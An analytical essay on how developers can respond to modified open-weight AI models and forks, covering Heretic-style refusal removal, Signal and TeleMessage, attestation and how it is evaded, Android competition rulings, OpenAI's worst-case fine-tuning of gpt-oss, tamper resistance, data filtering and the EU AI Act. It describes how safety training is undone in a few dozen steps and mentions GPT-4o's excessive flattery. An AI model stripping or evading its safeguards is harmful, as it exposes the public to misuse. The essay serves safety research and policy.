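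Some people need a model that does not refuse. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, gave cybersecurity research and catching criminals as examples in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska, added that police might use one to simulate possible attacks. A company that defends a network may also need one to write a convincing phishing message, to test whether its staff would fall for it.

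Public hosting also lets researchers study the models. Sokhansanj could test 20 of them because anyone could download them, and 10a Labs could count copies because Hugging Face's pages are open. If hosts removed everything with "uncensored" in its name, modifiers could choose other names or move to other sites, as Heretic was preparing to do. Researchers would then know less about models that people were still using.

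There is some evidence of misuse, but it is limited. NPR mentions somebody in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended Heretic for help with scam calls. Neither case shows that the model made a crime possible. But misuse is hard to detect when models run offline, so the shortage of documented cases is weak evidence of safety. Meanwhile, the number of models listed on Hugging Face that were altered by one common method grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026.

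Hosts can require users to identify themselves and explain their purpose before downloading these models, rather than deleting the models or leaving them open to everyone. This would slightly delay security researchers and give the host a record if something went wrong. As with any vetted access to weights, one leaked copy would let people bypass the restriction, so it would mainly deter casual users, who are the least likely to look for another source.

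The argument from security research is much weaker for models that undress people in photographs or imitate a particular actress. A researcher who studies abuse may need a few of them, under supervision, but nobody needs thousands on a public site where anyone can try them. Each use also has an identifiable victim. Hugging Face's rules already prohibit this material, so the company could remove it without deciding whether language models should be allowed to answer every question.

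## Cutting modified versions off from services and support

Developers who cannot remove a modified version may still be able to make it less useful by blocking its access to services they run. Many programs rely on such services, which include servers that deliver messages, app stores and programming interfaces (sets of commands through which one program uses another's functions). A blocked copy still runs, but it may lose most of its usefulness.

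Cutting off a modified copy works only if the copy needs the service and the developer can recognise it when it connects. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, has had trouble recognising modified copies.

### Signal's objection to LibreSignal

Signal's code is open source, but its users exchange messages through servers that its developers run and pay for. In December 2013 the developers began sharing this network with CyanogenMod, a modified version of Android whose team ran a separate server for its own messaging client. The arrangement, called federation, let the two servers pass messages to each other, as email providers' servers do. CyanogenMod's team gave up its client in February 2016. Three months later Moxie Marlinspike, Signal's founder, wrote that the arrangement had made the app worse for users and slowed its development.

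In the same month, Marlinspike objected to LibreSignal, a third-party version of Signal for people who did not want Google's services on their phones. According to LibreSignal's closing notice, quoted in the forum thread *Is Signal a non-free software?*, he was "not OK" with its use of his company's servers and the name Signal. The team abandoned the project on 24 May. The official app later added much of what LibreSignal's users had wanted.

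LibreSignal's developers stopped when Marlinspike objected, so he did not have to block it. At least one later third-party client reportedly identifies itself to Signal's servers by its own name and version, which would make it easy to block, but Signal has let it connect. In July 2025 the review site Is it really FOSS? found that people could still use alternative clients, and described the rule about names and servers as the founder's preference.

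Marlinspike argues more broadly in *Reflections* (moxie0, 2016) that when many organisations run their own clients and servers, a new feature works properly only after all of them adopt it. WhatsApp could encrypt the messages of more than a billion people with one update, whereas nobody can do that for email. A person who keeps an outdated client also limits everyone who writes to them. Marlinspike had seen a small version of this on GitHub, where some third-party apps did not display the form he had set up for bug reports, so he kept getting reports that only said the program didn't work.

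*An Objection to 'The ecosystem is moving'* replies that HTTP, one of the protocols the original essay calls stuck in time, carries the web, and nobody uses the essay's argument to say that people should give up on the web. This is a good answer to the claim that shared protocols cannot progress, but a weaker one on security, because an unsafe messaging client exposes both sides of a conversation, while an unsafe browser mostly harms the person who chose it.

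Marlinspike also pointed out that people who dislike Signal's decisions can take its code and run their own network. But a fork with its own server could no longer reach Signal's users, as one participant noted in *Any interest in including a rebrand of Signal?*, a thread on the forum of F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps. This participant considered those users Signal's only advantage over its rivals. Another replied that the licence required neither a new name nor a new server, and that Signal could not forbid people to rebuild the app. Both were right, since the licence covers the code but grants no right to use the servers.

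### TeleMessage's modified client

TeleMessage, an Israeli company, sold a modified Signal called TM SGNL to organisations that wanted to archive their staff's messages. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Reuters photograph showed Mike Waltz, the US national security adviser until that month, using it.

Micah Lee examined the source code of TeleMessage's Android app and found it almost identical to Signal's (Lee, 2025, *Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage, used by Trump officials, can access plaintext chat logs*). The app registered accounts on Signal's official servers and exchanged messages with ordinary Signal users, who could not tell that the other person was using a different app.

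TeleMessage had added code that copied each message into a second database on the phone after the app decrypted it. The app periodically sent these copies to TeleMessage's archive server, which was supposed to forward them to the customer's email or file server. Customers with Microsoft 365 instead collected them once a day.

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices in a conversation can read its messages. TeleMessage advertised end-to-end encryption from the phone to the customer's archive, but its own server received readable text on the way. Anyone on the internet could send requests to that server. A hacker told Lee on a Saturday night that they had broken in. By Monday, a second hacker had downloaded a large cache of files and TeleMessage had suspended the service. Two weeks later, the group DDoSecrets published 410 gigabytes of data from the server's memory. The customers included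 Washington's police, JP Morgan and hundreds of others.

Lee had studied the code for only a few days and assumed that the iPhone version worked the same way, but the break-ins support his main conclusion. heise online's *Signal speaks out on the TeleMessage affair* suggests that the attackers probably used login details that TeleMessage had written into the app, while Lee emphasises that the server was open to requests from anyone. In both explanations, the weakness was in what TeleMessage had added.

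The Signal Foundation responded that it could not guarantee the privacy or security of unofficial versions, according to heise online. That was reasonable, but it did not help people whose messages were already in the archive, some of whom had installed the official app. It is unclear whether Signal knew that TM SGNL was using its servers. TeleMessage itself ended the service by suspending it.

Signal's known objection to third-party clients had therefore stopped a volunteer project but not a company with government customers. The open-source licence was more useful. TM SGNL's code was under the AGPL, and TeleMessage had posted it on its website, where Lee found it, but the posted iPhone code seems to have been ordinary Signal without the archiving additions.

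### Proving which program is running

A server normally knows only what a client sends it. If a modified app sends the same name, version and type of messages as the official one, the server cannot tell them apart. Attestation tries to solve this with evidence from the device:

1. The server sends the phone a random number.
2. A protected part of the phone's system, which ordinary apps cannot alter, identifies the app and the developer who signed it.
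3. It signs this information, together with the random number, using a secret key.
4. The server checks the signature and looks for the app on its list of approved versions.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. Signal could in principle have rejected TM SGNL this way, because TeleMessage did not have the key Signal uses to sign its official app.

Attackers have several ways around the check. They may extract a secret key from a phone, or exploit a flaw in its operating system so that it reports the wrong app as genuine. A modified client may also forward the server's request to an unmodified phone and return that phone's response, unless the system ties each response to a particular connection.

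Attestation also doesn't show what happens to messages after an approved program receives them. Messages are readable once they reach a phone, as Lee notes, and police sometimes recover them this way. TeleMessage could have written a separate program to record the screen while the official Signal app was open, and Signal's servers would have detected only an approved client.

Most of the burden would fall on people whose changes are harmless. Even someone who compiles Signal's published source without changing it gets a copy that lacks the official signature. People who avoid Google's services, as LibreSignal's users did, would also have trouble because Android developers usually rely on Google for attestation. Signal could approve particular forks by adding their keys to its list, but it would then have to review every release or trust the forks' developers not to add their own archive.

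Messaging networks might do better to use attestation for warnings than for bans. Signal could tell users when someone in a conversation is using an unrecognised client and let them decide what to write. Many people would ignore the warning, but an official discussing military plans would have a reason to notice it. Volunteers could also keep their forks.

### Android and competition law

Google has had much more to withhold from forks than Signal. It publishes Android's source code, so anyone can fork it, but it keeps the Play Store, its search app and many programming interfaces to itself. Apps written for those interfaces do not work properly without them, and fixing the apps is expensive. About 80% of smart mobile devices ran Android in July 2018, according to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules.

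By 2011, Google was also using a contract to restrict forks. Phone makers that wanted the Play Store and Google Search had to sign an "anti-fragmentation agreement", which required all their Android devices to meet Google's compatibility standards, even devices without Google apps. A company therefore could not sell one phone with the Play Store and another with an incompatible fork. When Amazon looked for manufacturers for devices running Fire OS, its own fork of Android, six of the largest refused and told Amazon they were concerned about breaching these agreements.

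In 2018 the Commission decided that Google had abused its dominant position through this and other restrictions that protected its search business, and fined the company €4.34 billion. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the part of the decision about one type of revenue-sharing deal and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Google's appeal, according to its press release *Google Android* (2 July 2026).

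The outcome still leaves developers a lot of room to refuse modified versions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026) notes that the Commission did not dispute Google's right to set compatibility rules for devices that carried its apps. The abuse was applying the rules to devices without those apps. By the same reasoning, even a dominant messaging company could probably set security rules for clients that connect to its servers. It would have a much weaker case if it served only partners who promised never to distribute a modified client anywhere.

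Google had argued that incompatible versions would split Android into rival platforms, damage its reputation and let competitors profit from its work. The General Court replied that Google had chosen to publish the code. It also said Google had not shown why it couldn't protect its reputation by keeping the names "Google" and "Android" off incompatible devices, which would have restricted competition less. Mozilla had likewise required Debian to rename its modified version of Firefox.

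Google objected that a trademark would not have been enough. It also complained that the General Court had treated Android's growth as evidence that fragmentation did not threaten Android's survival, but had not asked whether Android would have grown as fast without the agreements. This complaint seems fair, because a platform's success under a restriction doesn't show how it would have done otherwise. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this ground of appeal as inadmissible, because it hears appeals only on points of law. It therefore did not decide whether a different name would have protected Google's reputation.

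Google's control of its programming interfaces also counted against it indirectly. Phone makers had to sign the anti-fragmentation agreement to get the interfaces, so the General Court treated the interfaces as an incentive to sign. A developer with a dominant product should therefore consider how its restrictions work together, including those that would be acceptable alone.

Refusing access can also be an abuse of market dominance. In 2021 Italy's competition authority fined Google €102 million for keeping JuicePass, an app from the energy company Enel, off Android Auto, its car dashboard software. The Star's *Google loses fight on Android Auto access, bodes ill for Big Tech* (2025) reports that Google had cited security concerns and the lack of a suitable template. The Court of Justice supported the Italian authority. According to Digital Watch's *Google loses European court battle over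 Android Auto access*, dominant companies must let other products work with theirs unless there is a valid security risk. JuicePass was an independent app, not a fork, but a fork's developer might make a similar argument, and a dominant company would then need evidence that the fork was unsafe.

Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026), in *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, a note for the law firm Skadden, expect the July judgment to make abuse of dominance easier to prove. The rules on abuse apply only to companies with a dominant position, which few open-source projects will ever have, so volunteers who run a small server can normally refuse service to anyone they like.

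### Models that run offline

Someone who runs a modified Llama model at home doesn't need to connect to Meta, so Meta can't require attestation through a server. Refusing technical support also matters little to someone who got the file from a stranger. A developer could withhold extras such as a hosted search tool or an official app, but users can usually find substitutes.

The services that a variant might still need mostly belong to other companies:

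| Who could refuse | What they could withhold | How users could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud service that runs models for customers | Access to the variant over the internet | Run it at home or on a rented server |
| A company that rents out servers | Computing power for a large model | Choose a smaller model |
| An app store | A phone app built on the variant | Use a website or desktop program |
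| A model catalogue such as Ollama's | Installation with one command | Download the file elsewhere |
| A payment company | Card payments to a site that offers variants | Use a free site |

Users' need for rented computers depends mostly on the model's size. An ordinary graphics card can hold a compressed model with eight billion weights. At four bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs about 35 gigabytes of memory, more than most home computers' graphics cards have, and one with 400 billion needs about 200 gigabytes. But someone who mainly wants a model that does not refuse requests may not need a large one, since size made little difference in Sokhansanj's tests.

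Companies also differ in how much they can see of what their customers run. A cloud company that offers a fixed list of models knows which ones it runs, so it can drop a variant in minutes. A company that rents out bare servers may know only that a customer's processors are busy. It could look for known variants by their digital fingerprints (short codes computed from a file's contents), but repackaging a variant changes its fingerprint. It would also have to inspect customers' files, which could drive away businesses with confidential data.

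Cloud services do not always do what the upstream developer wants. OctoAI, for example, kept running WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it. Sokhansanj found only one variant with its safeguards removed on OpenRouter, which suggests that most services have little interest in such models. That count doesn't show whether the companies behind the service had refused them or expected few customers for them.

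Payment companies pressured the model-hosting site Civitai over its models of real people. Civitai banned the models because it needed a way to take payments, but users moved many of them to Hugging Face. Payment companies would have even less influence over language models with their safeguards removed, because people mostly download those for free.

Another drawback of relying on payment companies is that they have little reason to distinguish carefully between harmful and harmless material. A card company's safest choice may be to reject a whole category, and a researcher with a legitimate model in that category may have nobody to appeal to. When a developer cuts off a fork, the fork's users at least know who made the decision.

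An upstream developer can still ask other companies to refuse a variant. A cloud company that also sells the official model and wants to keep doing so should be the most likely to agree. After the Android judgment, a dominant developer could probably keep variants off its own service, but it would take a greater legal risk by supplying its best model only to cloud companies that agreed not to host anyone's modified versions.

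Such refusals are likely to affect businesses more than private users. A business that sells a phone app built on a model with its safeguards removed needs an app store, a payment company and probably a rented server, and losing any of them could close it. Someone who runs the same model at home needs none of these services after downloading it.

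## Testing for modification before release and making it harder

Most of the responses described so far begin after other people have copies. Open-weight developers can't count on a later fix the way software developers can, so they have to resolve more issues before anyone downloads the model.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it was an open-weight model, released in August 2025, that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

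An open-weight developer has to evaluate how its model could behave after other people modify it. Many developers have instead reported how often the released version refuses harmful requests, but that rate is of little use for predicting how a copy will behave once someone has removed its refusals. Developers can also release the weights with filters that block dangerous questions or answers, but anyone who runs the model can switch the filters off.

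### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they wanted to know whether an attacker could train the larger model to a "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

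"High" comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for grading dangerous capabilities. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The framework also covers models' ability to improve themselves, but the researchers left this out because they considered gpt-oss far from High in that area.

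*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has skilled staff, good training tools and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. They made one version that almost never refused an unsafe request, and trained others for biology, with access to a web browser, and for hacking, with access to a command line. They did not publish any of these weights.

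They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. For hacking, they compared them only with o3's.

| Test | What the model had to do | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form biology questions | Write answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Above the approximate expert score of 20%; about level with the other open models; below o3 |
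| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point above o3; about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory procedures | Below experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in experiments based on 52 unpublished procedures | Below experts and o3; clearly above the other open models |
| Professional hacking challenges | Break into a prepared target and find a hidden piece of text | Below o3; little or no better than the unaltered gpt-oss |
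| Simulated networks | Carry out an attack from start to finish | No successes without hints, for any model |

The first row gives the strongest reason to run this kind of test. The unaltered gpt-oss scored zero on those questions because it refused to answer them. An ordinary safety test would have counted that zero as a perfect result, but the altered model scored higher than the experts.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek with a browser. These results were slightly less reassuring than those from OpenAI's own tests, in which o3 beat the altered model on three out of four.

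Training for hacking achieved very little. The original model had not refused any of the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained version did not use its browser in 74% of its attempts, and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most of its failures came from ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too early.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

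The comparison with other open models was uneven because the researchers gave only their own model the extra training. DeepSeek or Kimi might have improved just as much with the same training, which would make gpt-oss's added risk smaller than it appeared. The unevenness therefore does not weaken OpenAI's case for releasing the model. The comparison with o3 requires more trust in OpenAI, because it is reassuring only if o3 was below High, and OpenAI made that judgment too.

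A bigger problem is that if each developer only has to show that its model adds little risk beyond that of models already available, a series of small increases could take open models past any risk threshold. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say that developers should also consider a model's absolute risk.

Even so, OpenAI did more than its competitors, or at least published more. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

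### Why the results go out of date

People will find better ways to use gpt-oss after its release, even though the published weights will never change. Someone could add new tools years later, for example, without altering the weights. Wallace and colleagues gave their altered models fairly simple tools and a limited amount of training data. They expect that specialised software, more data or a more elaborate set-up could get better results.

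Cheaper computing would also let attackers try more often. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would probably be noticed long before the last one when attacking a live system.

The comparison models also go out of date. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives Meta's small open model from August 2026 a score of 35 on its general index. Meta's previous open release, Llama 4 Maverick, came out 16 months earlier and scored 14.

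A new test of gpt-oss might therefore find that the model adds less to what attackers can already download than it did in 2025, but can do more harm with current tools. OpenAI could publish this finding and be more careful with its next release, but it could not withdraw the old model. The sensible precaution is to release only models that test well below the danger level. Developers can only guess how far below, because nobody knows how much the tools will improve.

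### What Google and Meta said in May 2026

The Financial Times journalists who used Heretic on Llama 3.3 also worked with the security company Alice to test modified models, including a version of Google's Gemma 3. According to The Irish Times, the Gemma version answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. Heretic's creator, Weidmann, told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

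In its reply, Google cited its pre-launch safety evaluations but did not say whether they included a model with its refusals removed. If Google tested only the version it released, the evaluations could not have shown what the journalists saw. Google may have tested altered versions without publishing the results.

The newspaper's tests showed that an altered model will answer a dangerous question. They did not show whether the answer would help anyone more than a search engine would, which OpenAI's study did try to measure. Alice had not told the companies about its findings before sharing them with the newspaper, but an earlier warning would have changed little because neither Google nor Meta could repair the copies people already had.

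Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses open models under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework before release and withholds versions with a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards.

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI systems. Meta rates each leading model before adding safeguards. A model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. It is "critical" if even continued development could do so, or if its release would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce that risk. Meta may release a model with either rating only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

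For open-weight releases, Meta says it will consider attackers who can train the model further. It also commits to doing its own training for dangerous tasks, to estimate the maximum capability others could achieve with the model. This is close to what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Meta also says it applies the same standards to open and closed models.

The framework sets a threshold for hacking ability in advance. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple challenges and rates it moderate risk or lower if it solves fewer than 75% in every category. Otherwise, Meta treats it as high risk and does not release it until harder tests are complete. Setting the threshold in advance is useful because a company with a finished model and a launch date has an incentive to lower its standard. The number of attempts matters a great deal, as the estimate of 367 for gpt-oss suggests, though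 OpenAI used different challenges, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The framework is less clear about what could make a high-risk model safe enough to publish. One example criterion, for a biology test, is that the model refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time. That makes sense for a model on Meta's servers, but someone modifying an open model can remove its refusals, so a high score would mean little unless the refusals survived further training. A high-risk rating ought to rule out an open release for now, but under the framework Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk makes that decision.

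Meta's framework also covers only part of what the journalists found. It applies only to harms that would be catastrophic and that existing tools could not cause in the same way, so a few lines of code to steal card details would not count. Meta deals with less extreme harms through other processes. Llama 3.3, the Meta model that the journalists altered, came out well before this version of the framework, so the framework does not show how Meta tested that model.

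Meta now promises to publish a risk report for each leading model it releases. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the testing of one such model in all three areas. Reports like this should make it easier to see whether Meta tests an altered version before each open release. Google's reply did not make clear whether Google does so.

### How quickly other people can undo safeguards

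A developer can also try to make a model harder to alter. Researchers often measure this tamper resistance in training steps. In each step, a program runs the model on a small batch of examples and adjusts its weights slightly.

By this measure, most safeguards are weak. Casper and colleagues report that people can undo leading safety methods within a few dozen steps. Inventors of tamper-resistant methods often claim that their models withstand thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack these models, even the best withstand only several hundred steps. Some methods are meant to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but fewer than 100 training examples can restore it, according to an *International AI Safety Report* update on technical safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

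This is probably because safety training changes how a model responds but leaves most of what it knows in place, so a modifier only has to undo the change in responses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has.

Removing safeguards can also damage a model in ways that are hard to predict, especially for the largest models. It may lose a little of its ability, as one of the Llama derivatives described earlier did, or behave differently on unrelated tasks. Someone who uses it for everyday work may get slightly worse answers without knowing why.

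Developers cannot rely on this damage to deter modification. OpenAI's researchers got gpt-oss to stop refusing while largely keeping its scores on general tests, although they had better tools than most modifiers. Safeguards that survive repeated training tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent, according to Casper and colleagues. Honest users would then have a worse model, while the safeguards might delay a determined attacker by only a few hours.

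### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If a model has never learned about a dangerous subject, a modifier gains much less by removing its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, leaving out text connected with biological weapons.

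Their filter had two stages:

1. They compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched all the training text and set aside each document that contained at least two of the terms.
2. A small AI classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the documents that the program had set aside and judged which of them to exclude.

The keyword search took little computing and cleared more than 90% of the documents. The classifier only had to check the rest, which took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

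The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had caught. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, which used selected material. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96% of the documents there. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, so both versions also removed a good deal of harmless biology material.

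The researchers then gave the models a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model trained on all the text got about half the answers right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on this test but just as well on unrelated subjects.

To measure tamper resistance, the researchers trained the filtered models on text about the subject filtered out of their original training data, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). The filtered models' resistance was substantial and lasted more than ten times longer than that of models with safeguards added after training.

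This is much better than the several hundred steps that other methods withstand, but the original training used 550 billion tokens, more than 1,800 times as much text as the attack. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable text may be harder, though they consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is. An attacker with the budget that OpenAI imagined could go well beyond 10,000 steps.

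Filtering would probably do more against casual modifiers. A tool like Heretic removes a model's refusals without adding any knowledge. If someone used it on a filtered model, the result would no longer refuse questions about biological weapons but would contain little information about them.

The knowledge can also come from outside the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. A second method, which scrambles how a model processes text on a dangerous subject, gave some protection against this. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the information in the prompt. Even with a search engine, a model that lacks the knowledge may be less useful to an attacker than one that has it, just as experts search better than beginners. Casper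 and colleagues know of no direct test of this with large models.

OpenAI got less encouraging results from filtering. It removed dangerous biology from gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved the amount it used from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After they trained both models to stop refusing requests, the two did about equally well on biology.

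The two studies are compatible. A model trained on half as many documents about a subject can still learn it from the rest, but O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove almost all of them. Their models were also far smaller than gpt-oss, and a larger model might learn more from whatever the filter missed. A developer who filters its data should therefore test the filtering by training the finished model on the missing subject, as both teams did in different ways.

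Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a different objection in the Financial Times. He warned that removing dangerous material could make a model "naive", so it would not notice when somebody was using it for "malicious purposes". For example, somebody might split a dangerous project into parts that each looked like ordinary laboratory work, and a model that knew nothing about weapons might help with all of them.

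This seems plausible, but it matters most for models that still refuse malicious requests. Once someone has removed a model's refusals, it will answer such requests even if it recognises them as malicious. The official version might refuse less reliably, which would mostly affect the hospitals and companies that run it. *Deep Ignorance* can't settle the question because the researchers did not train their models to hold conversations or follow instructions.

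Filtering appears to work for whole areas of science, according to Casper and colleagues, but not for general tendencies such as writing abuse. Hacking knowledge is especially difficult to filter because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that programming ability is very valuable to honest users but also useful for cyberattacks. A developer could leave virology out of a general-purpose model and lose few customers, but leaving out computer security would make the model much worse at writing secure code.

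### Delaying or withholding the weights

A developer that is unsure about its test results can run the model on its own servers before publishing the weights. During this trial, it can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards and cancel the open release if something goes badly wrong.

The developer can also let customers train their own copies of the model on its servers, without giving them the files. Casper and colleagues note that a developer doing this to prepare for an open release would not normally want to restrict what customers train on, because it needs to see how people would realistically misuse the model. The developer would therefore have to tolerate some harmful training for a while, though it could still observe and stop it.

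A trial of this kind probably underestimates the danger. People who want to use a model for a crime have good reason to wait for the weights, because they can then run it unobserved. The trial will therefore mostly reveal accidents, unexpected uses and less careful criminals. It cannot replace worst-case testing, in which the developer tries what it expects patient attackers to do after the weights are released.

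Meta appears to have staged its releases in 2026. In August, Muse Glimmer, which Artificial Analysis scored at 35, was open, while the company's strongest model, Muse Spark 1.2, which scored 57, was not. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, and Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. Meta's framework says the company would update its risk report when, for example, a model moves from closed to open. This is sensible because open release exposes the model to additional attackers who can retrain it.

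Developers can also release a model only in part or in a restricted form, but each approach gives up some of what people want from open weights.

| Approach | What the developer gains | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on company servers first, publish later | Time to find problems and change the plan | Private and offline use until the release |
| Publish a small model and keep the strongest one closed | Control over the most capable model | The chance to study or adapt that model |
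| Keep part of the model on a server | The power to refuse service | Offline use, and some speed |
| Lock the model to approved hardware | Some control over where it runs | The use of ordinary computers |
| Publish no weights | The power to monitor, update and withdraw the model | Private use, free adaptation and much independent research |

If a developer keeps only a small part of a model on a server, an attacker can often reconstruct it, and if the part is large, the user gains little by downloading the rest. Splitting a language model this way also slows it down, because it has to exchange data with the server for each piece of text it writes. A developer could instead publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on requests the developer has encrypted. According to Casper and colleagues, current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but gpt-oss-120b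 is more than a thousand times larger.

Withholding the weights altogether gives developers the most control, but it also gives up the most benefits. Independent researchers have learned a great deal from open models. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, let them study the safety of a model close to the best available without asking its developer's permission. Hospitals with private records and groups that work in minority languages would also lose the ability to run models offline and adapt them freely.

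Withholding weights is also less effective if competitors publish theirs anyway. When Meta returned to open weights in August, Mark Zuckerberg criticised American "restrictions" that he said benefit "foreign labs" (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Meta has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is partly right, because someone who cannot download an American model can often download a Chinese one that is nearly as good.

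Bengio and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that still holds, a single developer that withholds its weights may delay open models with similar capabilities by only a few months. That delay is useful if software maintainers use it to fix flaws the closed model can already find, or if governments use it to prepare for biological threats. It is much less useful if the developer keeps its test results private, because nobody else will know what to prepare for.

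## Who is legally answerable for a modified model

OpenAI and Meta decided for themselves how to test altered versions of their models. In the European Union, the AI Act now places legal duties on companies that release general-purpose models, including models that anyone can download. People who modify such models have far fewer duties, and someone who only removes a model's refusals will probably have none of a model developer's duties.

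### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act puts most of its duties for models on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies wherever the provider is based, and even if the model is free. When a developer uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face, the provider is the developer, not the site.

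The EU AI Act doesn't specify when someone who changes a model becomes the provider of the changed version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third as much computing as training the original.

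If the original model took 10^25 operations to train, the one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. The Financial Times journalists needed less than ten minutes to remove Llama 3.3's safeguards. In ten minutes, a graphics card that does 10^14 operations a second could do at most 6 × 10^16, less than one fifty-millionth of that threshold.

Ordinary fine-tuning also falls far short. The computing used to train a given model grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training text, so a modifier would need about a third as much text as the original developer used. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on 300 million tokens. A third of the original 550 billion is about 183 billion, or about 600 times as many.

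Modifiers often don't know how much computing the original model took. If they can't estimate it, they use a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. This can make the test much stricter. For a model without systemic risk that actually took 7 × 10^24 operations, the threshold falls from 2.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, though removing a model's refusals would still take far less computing than that.

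Merging is harder to classify. When developers estimate whether a merged model has passed the threshold for systemic risk, they must include the computing power used to train the original models. The guidelines do not settle whether the Commission would count modifications the same way. If it did, someone could become a provider in minutes by merging two large models.

The amount of computing used is a reasonable guide to how much a model has learned, but a poor one to whether somebody has removed its safeguards. The European Commission could argue that a change that used little computing still made a significant difference to systemic risk, because it describes the one-third test as only "indicative" and promises to assess each case. The guidelines are not binding on providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission says in its *General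 FAQ* that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computing. A modifier who had relied on that answer could fairly object to a stricter reading.

A modifier who becomes a provider must document only the changes and the new training data. If the original model carries systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the heavier duties described below. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present.

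### What the original developer still owes

Most people who modify a model don't become providers, so the original developer is usually the modified model's only provider. The developer's duties depend on the licence and on whether the model poses systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model that qualifies as open source | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
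| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
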